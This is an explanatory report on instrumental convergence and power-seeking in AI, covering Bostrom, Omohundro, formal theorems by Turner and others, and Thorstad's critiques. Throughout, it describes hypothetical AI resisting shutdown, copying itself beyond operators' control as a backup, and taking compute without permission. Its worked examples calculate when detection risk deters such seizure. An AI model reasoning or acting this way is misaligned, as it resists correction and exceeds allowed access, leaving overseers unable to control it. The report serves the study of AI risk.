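# Why AI systems might seek resources for almost any goal, and whether they need people for physical work

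## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means are useful for so many different goals that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. For example, a machine that proves theorems and a machine that makes paperclips would both achieve more with more computers, electricity and money. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence apply the thesis to systems whose goals nobody can know in advance, and many predict that a capable enough system would try to gather resources and influence that people would rather keep.

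An agent is anything, human or machine, that acts to bring about outcomes. A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. Filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for almost everyone, because people file to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they care about. Suppose someone builds a system whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi. A second rack of processors would let it calculate more decimals, so getting the rack becomes an instrumental goal, even though the system doesn't value processors for their own sake.

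Both examples are adapted from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, whose wording of the thesis later writers still quote. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) says that attaining certain instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values. The philosopher David Thorstad has since given separate names to the claim about what would be useful and the claim about what agents would do, and has questioned the step from the first to the second.

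Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, not wisdom or decency. An agent with more of this skill is more likely to notice which means would serve it, so he writes mostly about superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far exceeds any human at such reasoning. He adds that we may be able to predict that such a system would pursue a convergent means, but not how, since it could find routes that do not occur to us. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) compares this to playing chess against a much stronger program, where you can be fairly sure the program will win even though you cannot guess its next move.

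### From Minsky to Bostrom

The idea is older than its name. In one thought experiment, someone asks a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. The machine finds that it needs more computing power, so it turns the Earth into supercomputers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* credits the story to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares follow the textbook. The credit may be right, but there is little evidence for it. The entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, says only that the story "possibly originates" with Minsky.

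Minsky (1984) did publish a more general warning, in the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*. He expected people to stop writing out procedures and instead tell computers what they want done, leaving the programs to choose the means. He thought that giving programs a wider choice of methods would expose people to more accidents that they notice too late. He saw the ultimate risk in programs that pursue goals and make themselves more powerful by learning, because "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours.

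Minsky's worry there is about who picks the means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro added the claim that very different goals would lead to the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", his word for tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These systems would tend to model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, protect those goals from alteration, avoid harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

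Omohundro's standard example is a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, he points out that a robot can't win games once it is switched off, so a robot whose only goal was to win would resist being switched off. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, and it would steal resources, because more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. This would happen even if nobody programmed in hostility, as long as the robot had no goals besides chess.

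Bostrom kept the idea but dropped the word "drive", which suggests an urge that people feel and sometimes resist. Nobody would say a person has a drive to file a tax return, though filing is a fairly convergent goal in modern societies. The table lists the five convergent means Bostrom named, his reason for each, and a circumstance in which he says that reason weakens.

| Means | Why it helps with many final goals | Where the reason weakens |
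|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal | Software can copy itself, so the survival of one particular copy may matter little |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged) | An agent with the same goals tomorrow will act for them tomorrow | Others will only deal with the agent if it verifiably adopts new goals, such as honouring its commitments |
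| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning produces better decisions | The agent can rely on expert advice, or the improvement costs more than it brings in |
| Technological perfection | Better methods get more out of the same inputs | Learning and fitting in the new technology costs more than it saves |
| Resource acquisition | Materials, energy and computing power serve almost any project | The agent lacks the technology to gather resources cheaply or put them to use, or rivals already hold them |

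The rest of this report focuses on resources, meaning anything usable for many goals, chiefly *compute* (processing capacity, measured in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations), energy, money and human cooperation. It discusses the other means where they affect the pursuit of resources, as they often do, since an agent that has been shut down can't acquire anything. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) treats most of the items on such lists as ways of having power, roughly the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Much of the recent dispute among philosophers is about power in this broad sense, and Tarsney names J. Dmitri Gallow, Nathaniel Sharadin and Thorstad among the sceptics.

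The list of resources includes human cooperation, which was the basis of an early objection. Benson-Tilsen and Soares report that Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are convergent means too, so intelligent systems would have to become ethical. Waser accepts the form of Omohundro's reasoning but disputes its conclusion. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent of the kind they model would cooperate only as long as it gained more from cooperation than from force.

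### Why intelligence does not settle the goal

The argument for danger needs more than convergence. It also needs a reason to think that intelligence doesn't guarantee good values. If every sufficiently intelligent system cared about human welfare above all else, none would be devoted to calculating pi, so it would hardly matter that a system with that goal would have reasons to seize the power grid.

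Bostrom bases the claim on the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph, where every point is a possible agent. If intelligence is skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, the same skill can serve any goal. Bostrom sees no contradiction in a system that plans brilliantly to count grains of sand, strange as it would be.

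A natural objection is that a truly intelligent being would understand what is worth wanting, and would then want it. Bostrom's first answer draws on David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. But the thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might never form those beliefs despite being highly intelligent.

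Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain normally, except that he never minds pain that will come on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this indifference irrational. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on whether Parfit is right, because the man could still be excellent at planning around his odd preference, and that kind of skill gives an agent influence over the world. Someone can therefore believe that a fully rational being would be good and still expect that a very capable machine might not be fully rational in that sense.

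Orthogonality has some minor exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that wanted above all to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A larger limitation is that orthogonality is about which goals are possible, not which goals a given way of training will produce, and no developer would try to instil most of the goals on Bostrom's graph. Tarsney therefore adds the premise that it is hard to be confident, before releasing a system, that training has removed an unwanted tendency, though he is unsure whether this will turn out to be true. Orthogonality implies that intelligence does not guarantee safety, but the rest of the case for danger has to come from evidence about how people build and train these systems.

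### Which systems have goals

All of this presupposes a *goal-directed system*, here meaning one that selects its actions by how much it expects them to contribute to some outcome and adapts when circumstances change. Omohundro's definition in his talk is similar. It covers any system that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it, whether the system is built with neural networks, theorem provers or something else.

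The phrase "in the world" limits the claim to systems that can model their surroundings and act on them. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, summarises Omohundro's paper as a claim about the kind of AI that already exists, with a computer that plays chess as the example. Read that way, the claim would be false of ordinary chess programs. Such a program chooses only among legal moves, and buying a faster processor is not one of them, so it would never consider the purchase, however well it played. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, has a model of its surroundings that includes an off switch and a person who might reach for it, and it can act in ways that affect both. His argument concerns systems of that sort once they become sufficiently powerful, though the everyday example makes his assumptions about the robot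 easy to overlook.

Omohundro also argued that systems able to improve themselves would, in the long run, come to maximise expected utility. Such a system has a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is, and it picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. His reason was that any other pattern of choice leaves a system open to needless loss. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, using up time and energy and ending up no better off by its own standards.

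Researchers disagree about how strong this pressure is. Bostrom notes that an agent with somewhat incoherent beliefs loses little if it does not expect to meet anyone who would exploit them. Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximisation in his own model but doubts the argument that optimisation must produce it. This disagreement affects how far one can rely on the mathematics. Formal work usually assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, but the informal thesis needs only one that is reasonably good at choosing means.

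Today's AI agents meet the weaker standard, at least for the length of a task, because they select actions for the sake of an outcome and adapt when those actions fail. A large language model is a program that produces text based on patterns in its training data, and in Tarsney's view it is not particularly agentic on its own. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a browser, a code terminal or a payment account. A user states an objective in ordinary language, the model makes a plan, the surrounding software carries out the steps, and the model revises the plan based on the results.

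It is less clear that such an agent has any final goal of its own. The objective comes from the user and may lapse when the task is over, and nothing in this arrangement shows that the model values anything beyond that objective. This may not matter much for the question of resources, because the convergence thesis applies wherever a goal comes from. An agent told to finish a large computation by morning has a reason to get more chips whether or not it cares about the result. Researchers have to observe the agent to find out whether and how it acts on that reason, given its training and instructions.

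### Plans that need hands

Much of what a resource-seeking system could use is physical, and software cannot lift a server into a rack, wire a transformer or repair a pump. It can send instructions and payments, but a person or a machine has to do the physical work. Bostrom says little about this, although he argues that an agent would seek technology and resources in order to build physical things. He imagines a superintelligence with mature technology, including spacecraft that repair and copy themselves, so labour does not constrain it. He accepts that an agent may not find resources worth the effort if it has no easy way to acquire them or turn them into useful infrastructure. Software without a body is in a similar position unless it can get others to act for it.

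In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the chess robot seeks money to buy chess books and hire human tutors. The tutors would improve its chess, but the robot could use the same money to pay an electrician. A plan that needs physical work needs either robots that can do it or people who will. Unlike chips or electricity, people can ask what the work is for and refuse to do it.

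## Why would compute, energy, money and human help serve almost any goal?

Omohundro and Bostrom argue in much the same way that AI systems will seek resources. Written out in full, with the conditions that the two of them attach, the argument has five premises:

1. Achieving most goals takes physical or computational resources.
2. An agent with more of them can usually achieve its goal more fully or with a higher probability.
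3. The agent recognises this and chooses its actions by their expected contribution to its goal.
4. The expected gain from an attempt to get more exceeds the cost, including the risk that the attempt backfires.
5. The agent values nothing else that would rule the attempt out.

Software clearly needs some resources, since even adding two numbers takes a processor and electricity. It is less certain that having more would help, and how much it helps depends on the goal. An agent's reason to gather more resources also depends on what it would have to give up to get them and on its other values, so the same agent may have a strong reason to gather them in one situation and none in another.

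Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could use far more resources than the hardware that runs its mind and perhaps a virtual reality to live in. People gather far more than they need to live on, and he attributes much of this to social aims such as status and finding mates. A superintelligence with no rivals to impress could still use more, because the value of a resource depends on what the available technology can make of it. A system with mature technology could turn matter and energy into faster thinking, backups, defences or whole new populations. Even if it cared only about one small region of space, it could use resources from elsewhere to compute better plans for that region and to guard it.

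Bostrom admits that these extra uses bring steeply declining returns. He expects expansion to continue anyway because the cost of acquiring resources would also fall, since one self-copying space probe could begin colonising much of the universe for the price of a single launch. No such probe exists, and a system that has to rent servers and buy electricity pays for every additional unit, so declining returns can lead it to stop. The convergence thesis doesn't settle how far an agent would go, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes this point by noting that most people sometimes pursue money.

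### What each resource buys

Compute is the resource software uses most directly. With more compute, a program can search more possibilities, run faster or longer, or run several copies of itself at once. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, a reference page on a discussion site about reasoning and AI, lists extended hardware, backups and protection as things a system could make from basic resources, whatever its goal. An agent can also rent out spare processors or use them to do paid work.

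Extra compute doesn't help an agent that is limited by something other than calculation. A program that has to report tomorrow's noon temperature needs a thermometer, and it has to wait until noon. A program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly won't play better on a bigger machine. If a conjecture is false, no amount of compute will produce a valid proof of it.

Energy has wider uses, because moving, heating, manufacturing and calculating all consume it. The LessWrong article *Instrumental convergence* illustrates this with a huge structure built by unknown aliens. An observer could work out that its pipes carry materials and its superconducting cables carry power without knowing whether the aliens were making cars or computers. But turning electricity into compute requires chips, so a data centre whose chips are all running at full load gains little from a second power station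 until someone installs more.

An agent can also use the energy it has more efficiently. Omohundro expects systems to work hard at this, because finding a more efficient algorithm takes resources once and then saves them for as long as the system runs. An agent could therefore meet some of its predicted need for resources by improving its own code, without taking anything from anyone.

Where people accept money, it can buy processor time, electricity or an electrician's labor, so an agent may have a reason to get money before it knows what it will need. Omohundro describes a very poor system that accepts payment to change its own goals and promote a marketer's products. An agent would normally resist such a change, but it might agree if the alternative served its present goals even worse. Money doesn't help when a chip maker has no stock left, when a cloud company refuses a customer it can't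 identify, or when the agent has to wait for a natural event such as an eclipse.

Human help includes physical work, permission, information and access. People run the data centres, sign the contracts and hold the passwords, so a cooperative person may be able to supply compute, energy or money. The easiest way to get more processors may be to ask whoever allocates them. An agent can pay people to help or persuade them to. People add little to work that machines do far better, such as multiplying large numbers. Relying on them can also be risky if they would object to the goal once they understood it.

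The list of basic resources in Omohundro's talk and Bostrom's nearly identical list include neither money nor people. Money and human help are useful to almost any agent in a world where people own things, trade and do much of the physical work. An agent that had replaced all of this with its own machines would have no use for money, though it would still need energy and compute. The case for seeking money and human help therefore depends on the present economy, which could change.

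Since one resource can often buy another, an agent may want something it can't use directly. Omohundro's "resource balance principle" is that a system should divide resources among its parts so that a little more would do equal good in each. The same reasoning applies to a budget. If another pound spent on chips would help more than another pound spent on electricity, the agent should move spending towards chips until both would help equally. An agent that follows this rule will seek whatever is scarcest relative to its needs rather than pile up one resource for ever, and what is scarcest can change from week to week while the goal stays the same.

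The claim that resources help with "almost any goal" has exceptions. Some goals give an agent a reason to avoid resources. If a system's only goal is to use as little electricity as possible, its best plan may be to switch itself off. Other goals are so easy that the agent can already achieve them with what it has.

### A worked example

This example is an illustration with invented numbers. An agent's only goal is to prove a certain theorem. With c units of compute, it succeeds with probability

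1 − e^(−c/10)

so every further 10 units remove about 63% of the remaining chance of failure. The agent can start work with what it has, or it can first try to get 15 more units. Trying uses up 1 unit and carries a 10% risk that someone shuts the agent down, which means no proof. If nobody does, the agent ends up with 14 more units than it had at the start.

With 5 units of compute, the agent has a 39% chance of finding a proof if it doesn't try to get more. If it tries and survives, it has 19 units and an 85% chance. The probability of survival is 0.9, so trying gives it a 77% chance overall, and it tries. With 30 units, it already has a 95% chance. Extra compute would raise this to 98.8%, but the risk of shutdown lowers the overall chance to 89%, so it doesn't try. The agent has the same intelligence and goal in both cases and differs only in how much compute it starts with.

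Now suppose the value of the goal grows in proportion to compute, as it might for an agent that wants to run as many simulations as possible. Each unit of compute is worth one unit of value, and shutdown is worth nothing.

| Goal | Compute at the start | Staying | Trying for more | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove one theorem | 5 | 39% | 77% | Try |
| Prove one theorem | 30 | 95% | 89% | Stay |
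| Value in proportion to compute | 5 | 5 | 17.1 | Try |
| Value in proportion to compute | 30 | 30 | 39.6 | Try |

The agent with the theorem stops trying once it has about 20.5 units. The agent with the open-ended goal also stops, but only at 126 units. The prize is still 15 units, but each attempt carries a 10% risk of losing everything, and the agent now has more to lose. Unlimited acquisition therefore requires growing opportunities as well as an unbounded goal. If each successful attempt doubled the agent's current compute, c, it would always try again, because 0.9 × 2c is greater than c however large c is. It would do so even though its chance of surviving twenty attempts in a row is only about 12%.

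### What the incentive depends on

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that whether extra resources become useful to an AI system as a means to its goals depends on the system and the constraints it operates under.

If an agent can only achieve its goal or fail, and already has a 95% chance of success, more resources can raise that chance by at most 5 percentage points. If it is safe without them, it has no reason to accept a shutdown risk above 5% to get them. In the example, the exact limit is 3.8%, because 15 more units still leave some chance of failure. For an agent with 5 units, the limit is 54%. A modest chance of detection can therefore deter a system that has nearly everything it needs, but has little effect on one that is far from its goal.

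Only the risk added by taking the extra compute counts against taking it. The example assumes that nobody would shut the agent down if it left the extra compute alone. If its operators were instead thinking of replacing it, and it faced the same 10% risk either way, then with 30 units it would compare 86% with 89% and try to take the extra compute. Resources can also make an agent safer, as with the backup systems and defences that Bostrom mentions. A copy running on a machine outside the operators' control would be a backup, so an attempt that looks dangerous in the short run might reduce the total risk in the long run.

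If there were no risk of shutdown, the theorem-prover would spend anything up to the 15 units it stood to gain, even if it already had 30, because any net increase would slightly raise its chance of success. So in this example, where the goal is fixed, the risk is the main thing that stops it from seeking more. In practice, compute also has other uses and costs money, so an agent with several things to do would stop earlier.

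The extra resources also have to arrive in time to be useful. If the proof is due before the extra units can arrive, seeking them means giving up 1 unit and taking a 10% risk without any benefit. The agent's chance of success would fall from 39% to 30%, so it doesn't seek the extra compute. An agent that cares only about finishing a task within the hour has no use for a power station that takes years to build, but it may still want rented processors that are ready in minutes. An agent with a long horizon has a reason to start early because, according to Omohundro, it can use what it acquires for longer and gains an advantage by acquiring it before rivals do.

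Some agents might care about the distant future but discount it, giving less weight to outcomes the later they come. It would be natural to expect such an agent to stop expanding eventually, since resources that arrive in a million years would be worth almost nothing to it today. Bostrom answers that the cost of getting them would also fall in the distant future, so the agent would discount that too. In symbols, suppose that an acquisition costs K, brings in resources worth B after a delay d, and takes place at time t. For an agent that discounts at rate r, its value today is

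e^(−rt) × (B·e^(−rd) − K).

Whether this is positive depends only on the bracket, which does not contain t. So if B, K and d stay the same, an acquisition that is worthwhile now will be worthwhile at every later date. Discounting can still make an agent reject investments that take a long time to pay off.

The remaining condition is that the agent has no competing value strong enough to stop it. Suppose the agent with 5 units also dislikes taking compute without permission as much as it would dislike a 40-percentage-point drop in its chance of a proof. An attempt to take compute would raise that chance by only 37 points, so the agent wouldn't try. A fixed dislike is less reliable when the goal is open-ended, because a large enough opportunity will outweigh it. A strict prohibition avoids that problem, as long as the agent recognises the cases it covers.

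Omohundro recommends countering the drives by building systems with cooperative goals and by creating and enforcing laws. Cooperative goals make the resources less attractive to take, and enforcement makes taking them riskier. By the figures above, enforcement alone would deter the agent that has 5 units only if it caught that agent more than half the time. An operator might do better to supply the compute openly. With 21 units, an agent working on the theorem would no longer find it worthwhile to try to take more, but one with the open-ended goal would still have a strong reason to.

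### Agents that settle for enough

So far the agent has always chosen the option with the highest expected value. A *satisficer* instead accepts any option whose expected value reaches a set level. The forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes one that values each paperclip at one unit and has a target of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected total is 9, so it stops making them and doesn't keep recounting the ones it has.

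Bostrom gives a similar-looking example of an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, but this agent is a maximiser with a limited goal. After making the paperclips, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check helps less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking, and keeps acquiring resources to do so, as long as nothing else it could do has a higher expected utility. Bostrom adds the condition that acquiring resources has no relevant downside for the agent.

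The threat of shutdown might not deter the agent from running more tests. In the proof example, shutdown meant failure because the proof did not yet exist. The 32 paperclips would still exist after someone switched the agent off, so it would lose only the chance to find and correct a mistake. A threat to melt the paperclips down would deter it far more. An agent that was 99.9% sure of success would not accept more than a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing them, however many tests it could run.

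A satisficer avoids this endless checking, but it may still gather resources to make success more certain. In the proof example with 5 units, a satisficer that requires a 35% chance of success can keep the compute it has, but one that requires 70% must try for more. With 30 units and a required chance of 85%, both options are acceptable, since staying gives a 95% chance and trying for more gives 89%. The definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which it will choose. If it took the first acceptable plan it found, it might gather compute it didn't need.

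The worry in the post's title applies to satisficers that can change themselves or build other systems. A maximiser with the same goal would often reach the required level easily, so a satisficer could accept a plan to become one or build one. "Want" seems too strong a word for this, since a satisficer that can reach its level by ordinary means has no reason to prefer the more drastic plan or to avoid it. But a plan to build a maximiser may be simple to find.

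A designer could set an upper limit on the goal as well as a lower one. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) presents an algorithm for agents that aim to keep an expected total within an interval. If the top of the interval is the highest total the agent could achieve, the agent starts out as a form of satisficer, but the algorithm can then lead it to avoid maximising in more situations than a satisficer would. In the proof example, an agent with a target between 35% and 50% could stay at 39%, while the attempt that gives 77% would overshoot. Limiting the goal doesn't necessarily limit the means, since an agent could use a whole data centre to reach a modest target. But the algorithm can handle several measures at once, so a designer could include compute use as one of them and limit it directly.

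## What has been proved about agents and resources?

The agent in that example had a known goal and known odds, so we can't infer much about other agents from its choices. Several researchers have tried to prove more general results by describing a class of agents and situations, then working out what all or most of those agents would do. Only the earliest proof deals with resources directly. The later ones concern options, meaning the range of futures an agent can still bring about, and applying them to chips, electricity and money requires a further argument.

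### Taking from one region to use in another

Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagine a universe that consists of separate regions. Time passes in steps, and at each step the agent decides how much of its stock of resources to put into each region and what to do there. Each region then returns something, which may be more or less than the agent put in. As Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, sets out the model, the stock changes like this:

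stock at the next step = resources held back + resources returned by all regions

The agent also assigns a utility to the condition of each region at each step, and it picks the plan with the highest sum of these utilities.

The theorems use a *cheap lunch*, a plan for one region that always returns at least the resources the agent put in and sometimes returns more. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, already has an optimal plan, and has enough resources to start a cheap lunch there. Adding the lunch gives it a plan that is just as good, because the agent gets back at least what it put in. If the extra resources would also let it do better elsewhere than it could with nothing from that region, then every optimal plan gets resources from the region.

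Another theorem covers an agent that cares about the region. Suppose the region's fate can change the agent's total utility by at most c. If using the region would add more than c elsewhere, every optimal plan still takes resources from it. For example, if ruining a wetland would lower the agent's utility by at most 10 units, and draining it would add 12 units elsewhere, no optimal plan leaves the wetland alone. The same comparison applies to the theorem-prover whose utility function penalized taking compute without permission.

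Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world of bits. A bit can be 1 (unspent), 0 (spent) or X (disordered). The agent gains one unit of energy by burning a 1, which turns it into an X, and it can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It values each 1 by the weight of the region it is in. Suppose people live in a region with weight 1 and another region has weight 3. Each time the agent burns a 1 in the people's region, it loses one unit of value but gains the energy to make a 1 worth three units in the other region. It will keep doing this until it runs out of 1s to burn in the people's region or 0s to fill in the other. If the weights are swapped, it burns 1s in the other region to fill 0s in the people's region.

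The direction of the transfer therefore depends on weights that somebody has to put into the model. Thorstad objects that the model gives no reason to think designers would choose a low weight for people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect trouble even with a high weight, because the agent would push the region to an extreme and human preferences are too complicated for an extreme to satisfy. They may be right, but the theorems don't establish this claim about human preferences. Thorstad also suggests a simple safeguard in which the agent estimates how likely people are to judge an act non-catastrophic and ignores acts that score too low. The model doesn't show whether anyone could train a system to do this reliably.

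The way the model treats opposition limits how far it applies to people. A region changes only through its own current condition and what the agent does there, so no rival ever acts against the agent. Resistance can only reduce what the region returns, and a region that takes more resources to strip than it yields is not a cheap lunch. The theorems give an indifferent agent a reason to use what people have, but they don't determine whether it would trade for those resources or take them. A plan counts as getting resources out of a region whenever the region returns something the agent didn't put in, so a plan to buy chips from willing sellers meets that definition as well as a plan to steal them.

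### Power as an average over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. The model does not divide the world into regions or list resources. It consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state.

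The *discount rate*, written γ, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.5 a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much as the same reward now. A higher γ means a more patient agent, unlike in economics, where a higher discount rate means less patience. An optimal policy is one with the highest total discounted reward, and Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

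They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by how well the agent could do from a state, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s, γ) is the discounted total reward the agent gets from s if it follows the best policy for that reward function. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

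For example, an agent in a shutdown state stays there for ever, so V is R + γR + γ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average R is 1/2, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2. In a state where the agent can either stay for ever or move to one other state and stay there, it gets the larger of two random rewards, so POWER is 2/3. With three states to choose from, including the current one, POWER is 3/4. Each added option increases POWER by less than the one before.

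### What "most" means

Suppose an agent must choose between shutdown and two other end states, A and B, and will stay forever in whichever it picks. If the three rewards are independent random draws from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best one time in three.

We can get the same answer by counting, without assuming anything about probability. We assign any three different rewards to the three states in every possible order. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) do this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* for the video game Pac-Man, where the player is killed by a ghost, reaches a cherry or reaches an apple. The table below uses their numbers, with shutdown in place of the ghost.

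| Reward for shutdown | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | A |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | A |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | B |

Shutdown is best in two of the six rows, and staying on is best in four. This is what "most reward functions" means in these theorems. For any reward function you start with, you look at all the ways of reassigning its rewards to states, which are its permutations. State s has more POWER than state s′ for "most" reward functions if

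number of permutations where s has more POWER ≥ number where s′ has more

The "≥" sign allows the two numbers to be equal, so "most" can mean half. Turner and colleagues add conditions under which the inequality does not also hold in reverse, so the numbers cannot be equal in every case. The count also gives every permutation equal weight, though they acknowledge in a footnote that some may be likelier than others in practice.

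### Two theorems on options

Let F(s) be the set of courses the agent could follow from state s, each recorded as the discounted number of visits to each state. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if you can swap the labels of some pairs of states in F(s′) so that every course in it is also in F(s). Informally, the agent can do everything from s that it can do from s′, though perhaps in different places.

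The first theorem is that if F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then for every discount rate, s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward functions. The second theorem is about actions. Suppose the courses open after action a contain a copy of those open after action a′, and the agent can enter either set of states only by choosing between these actions now. Then for every discount rate, a is optimal at least as often as a′ for most reward functions.

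Both proofs start with any reward function that favours the smaller set of courses and swap its rewards according to the relabelling. The larger set now has a copy of everything that made the smaller one attractive, so the new reward function favours the larger set. Repeating the swap restores the original function, so no two functions turn into the same one. Therefore, at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

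Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, so Turner and colleagues prove another result for agents that maximize only their average reward in the very long run. These agents tend to avoid any given end state when others are available. Models of a task often represent shutdown as a single end state, and in those models most reward functions lead the agent to avoid it. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

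These results do not follow from the definition of power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the action with more POWER is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. POWER is an average of how well the agent could do across goals, while the second theorem is about how often an action is optimal. A state can therefore have high POWER because it is excellent for a few goals, even if going there is a worse choice for the rest.

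None of these theorems is specifically about resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies with γ close to 1 "tend to seek power by accumulating resources", to the detriment of other agents, but they have not proved it. Whether the theorems support this conjecture depends on the environment. Suppose an agent can either stay poor and choose between two end states, or first earn money and then choose among five others. With random rewards, earning the money is best five times in seven. If earning it takes so long that only one end state is still available afterwards, it is best one time in three. Before applying the theorems to compute or money, one has to show that getting the resource makes more futures possible than it rules out.

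### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real systems are almost never optimal. Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting argument doesn't need them to be. It needs only that the procedure that determines the agent's choices is *retargetable*, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The settings might be a reward function, or anything else that steers the result. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. If every setting that leads to A has n permutations that lead to B instead, and no two settings share a permutation, then

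number of permutations that favour B ≥ n × number that favour A

In the table above, n is 2, because four rows favour staying on and two favour shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli also consider the opening of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with five possible first moves. For any four of these moves, an agent that picks the move with the highest reward chooses one of the four at least four times as often as it chooses the fifth, counted over permutations. The same holds for an agent that doesn't know the rewards, tries moves at random for a while and then settles on the one that looks best.

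The condition is broad enough to cover even an agent that picks an end state at random, which would survive the ghost two times in three without aiming at anything. It does exclude an agent that makes the same choice whatever its settings. A tendency in this sense describes how often certain results occur, so finding one doesn't show that the agent planned anything.

More capable agents may be easier to redirect by changing their rewards, because they explore more. In one version of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent earns a fixed reward for each type of item it holds at the end. Suppose it can get a key in the first room or a sword a few rooms away. If the key is worth more, a competent agent may stay in the first room, and swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so no change in the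 rewards will send it to the sword. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far more of the game, can probably be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that training them with most reward functions will therefore produce agents that seek power. They list exceptions, including an AI whose interests match people's and a system that nobody can retarget.

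Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended this work in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Thorstad says their result, like the others, is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not about achieving power itself.

### Thorstad's challenges to the count

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues give little support to the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. One of his challenges, which he calls *premise shifting*, is that the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe depends on agents seeking enough power to permanently disempower people. Keeping options open might not take many resources. POWER is also the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent has, so it is useful even to an agent that wants to save the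 whales.

Turner and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They call the step to resources a conjecture and write that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The challenge is also less damaging to the weaker claim that many agents would have a reason to gather some resources, since this requires only that the resources make more futures possible than they rule out. But the support for that claim comes from facts about the resource and the environment, and the theorem adds a way of counting what follows from those facts.

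Thorstad uses the term *threat durability* for the requirement that a threat shouldn't have an easy fix. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. Suppose ten such states replace shutdown in the small case, while A and B remain. There are now twelve end states, each equally likely to have the highest reward. The counting argument used to predict that an agent would avoid shutdown now implies that it will go to Dreamland ten times in twelve.

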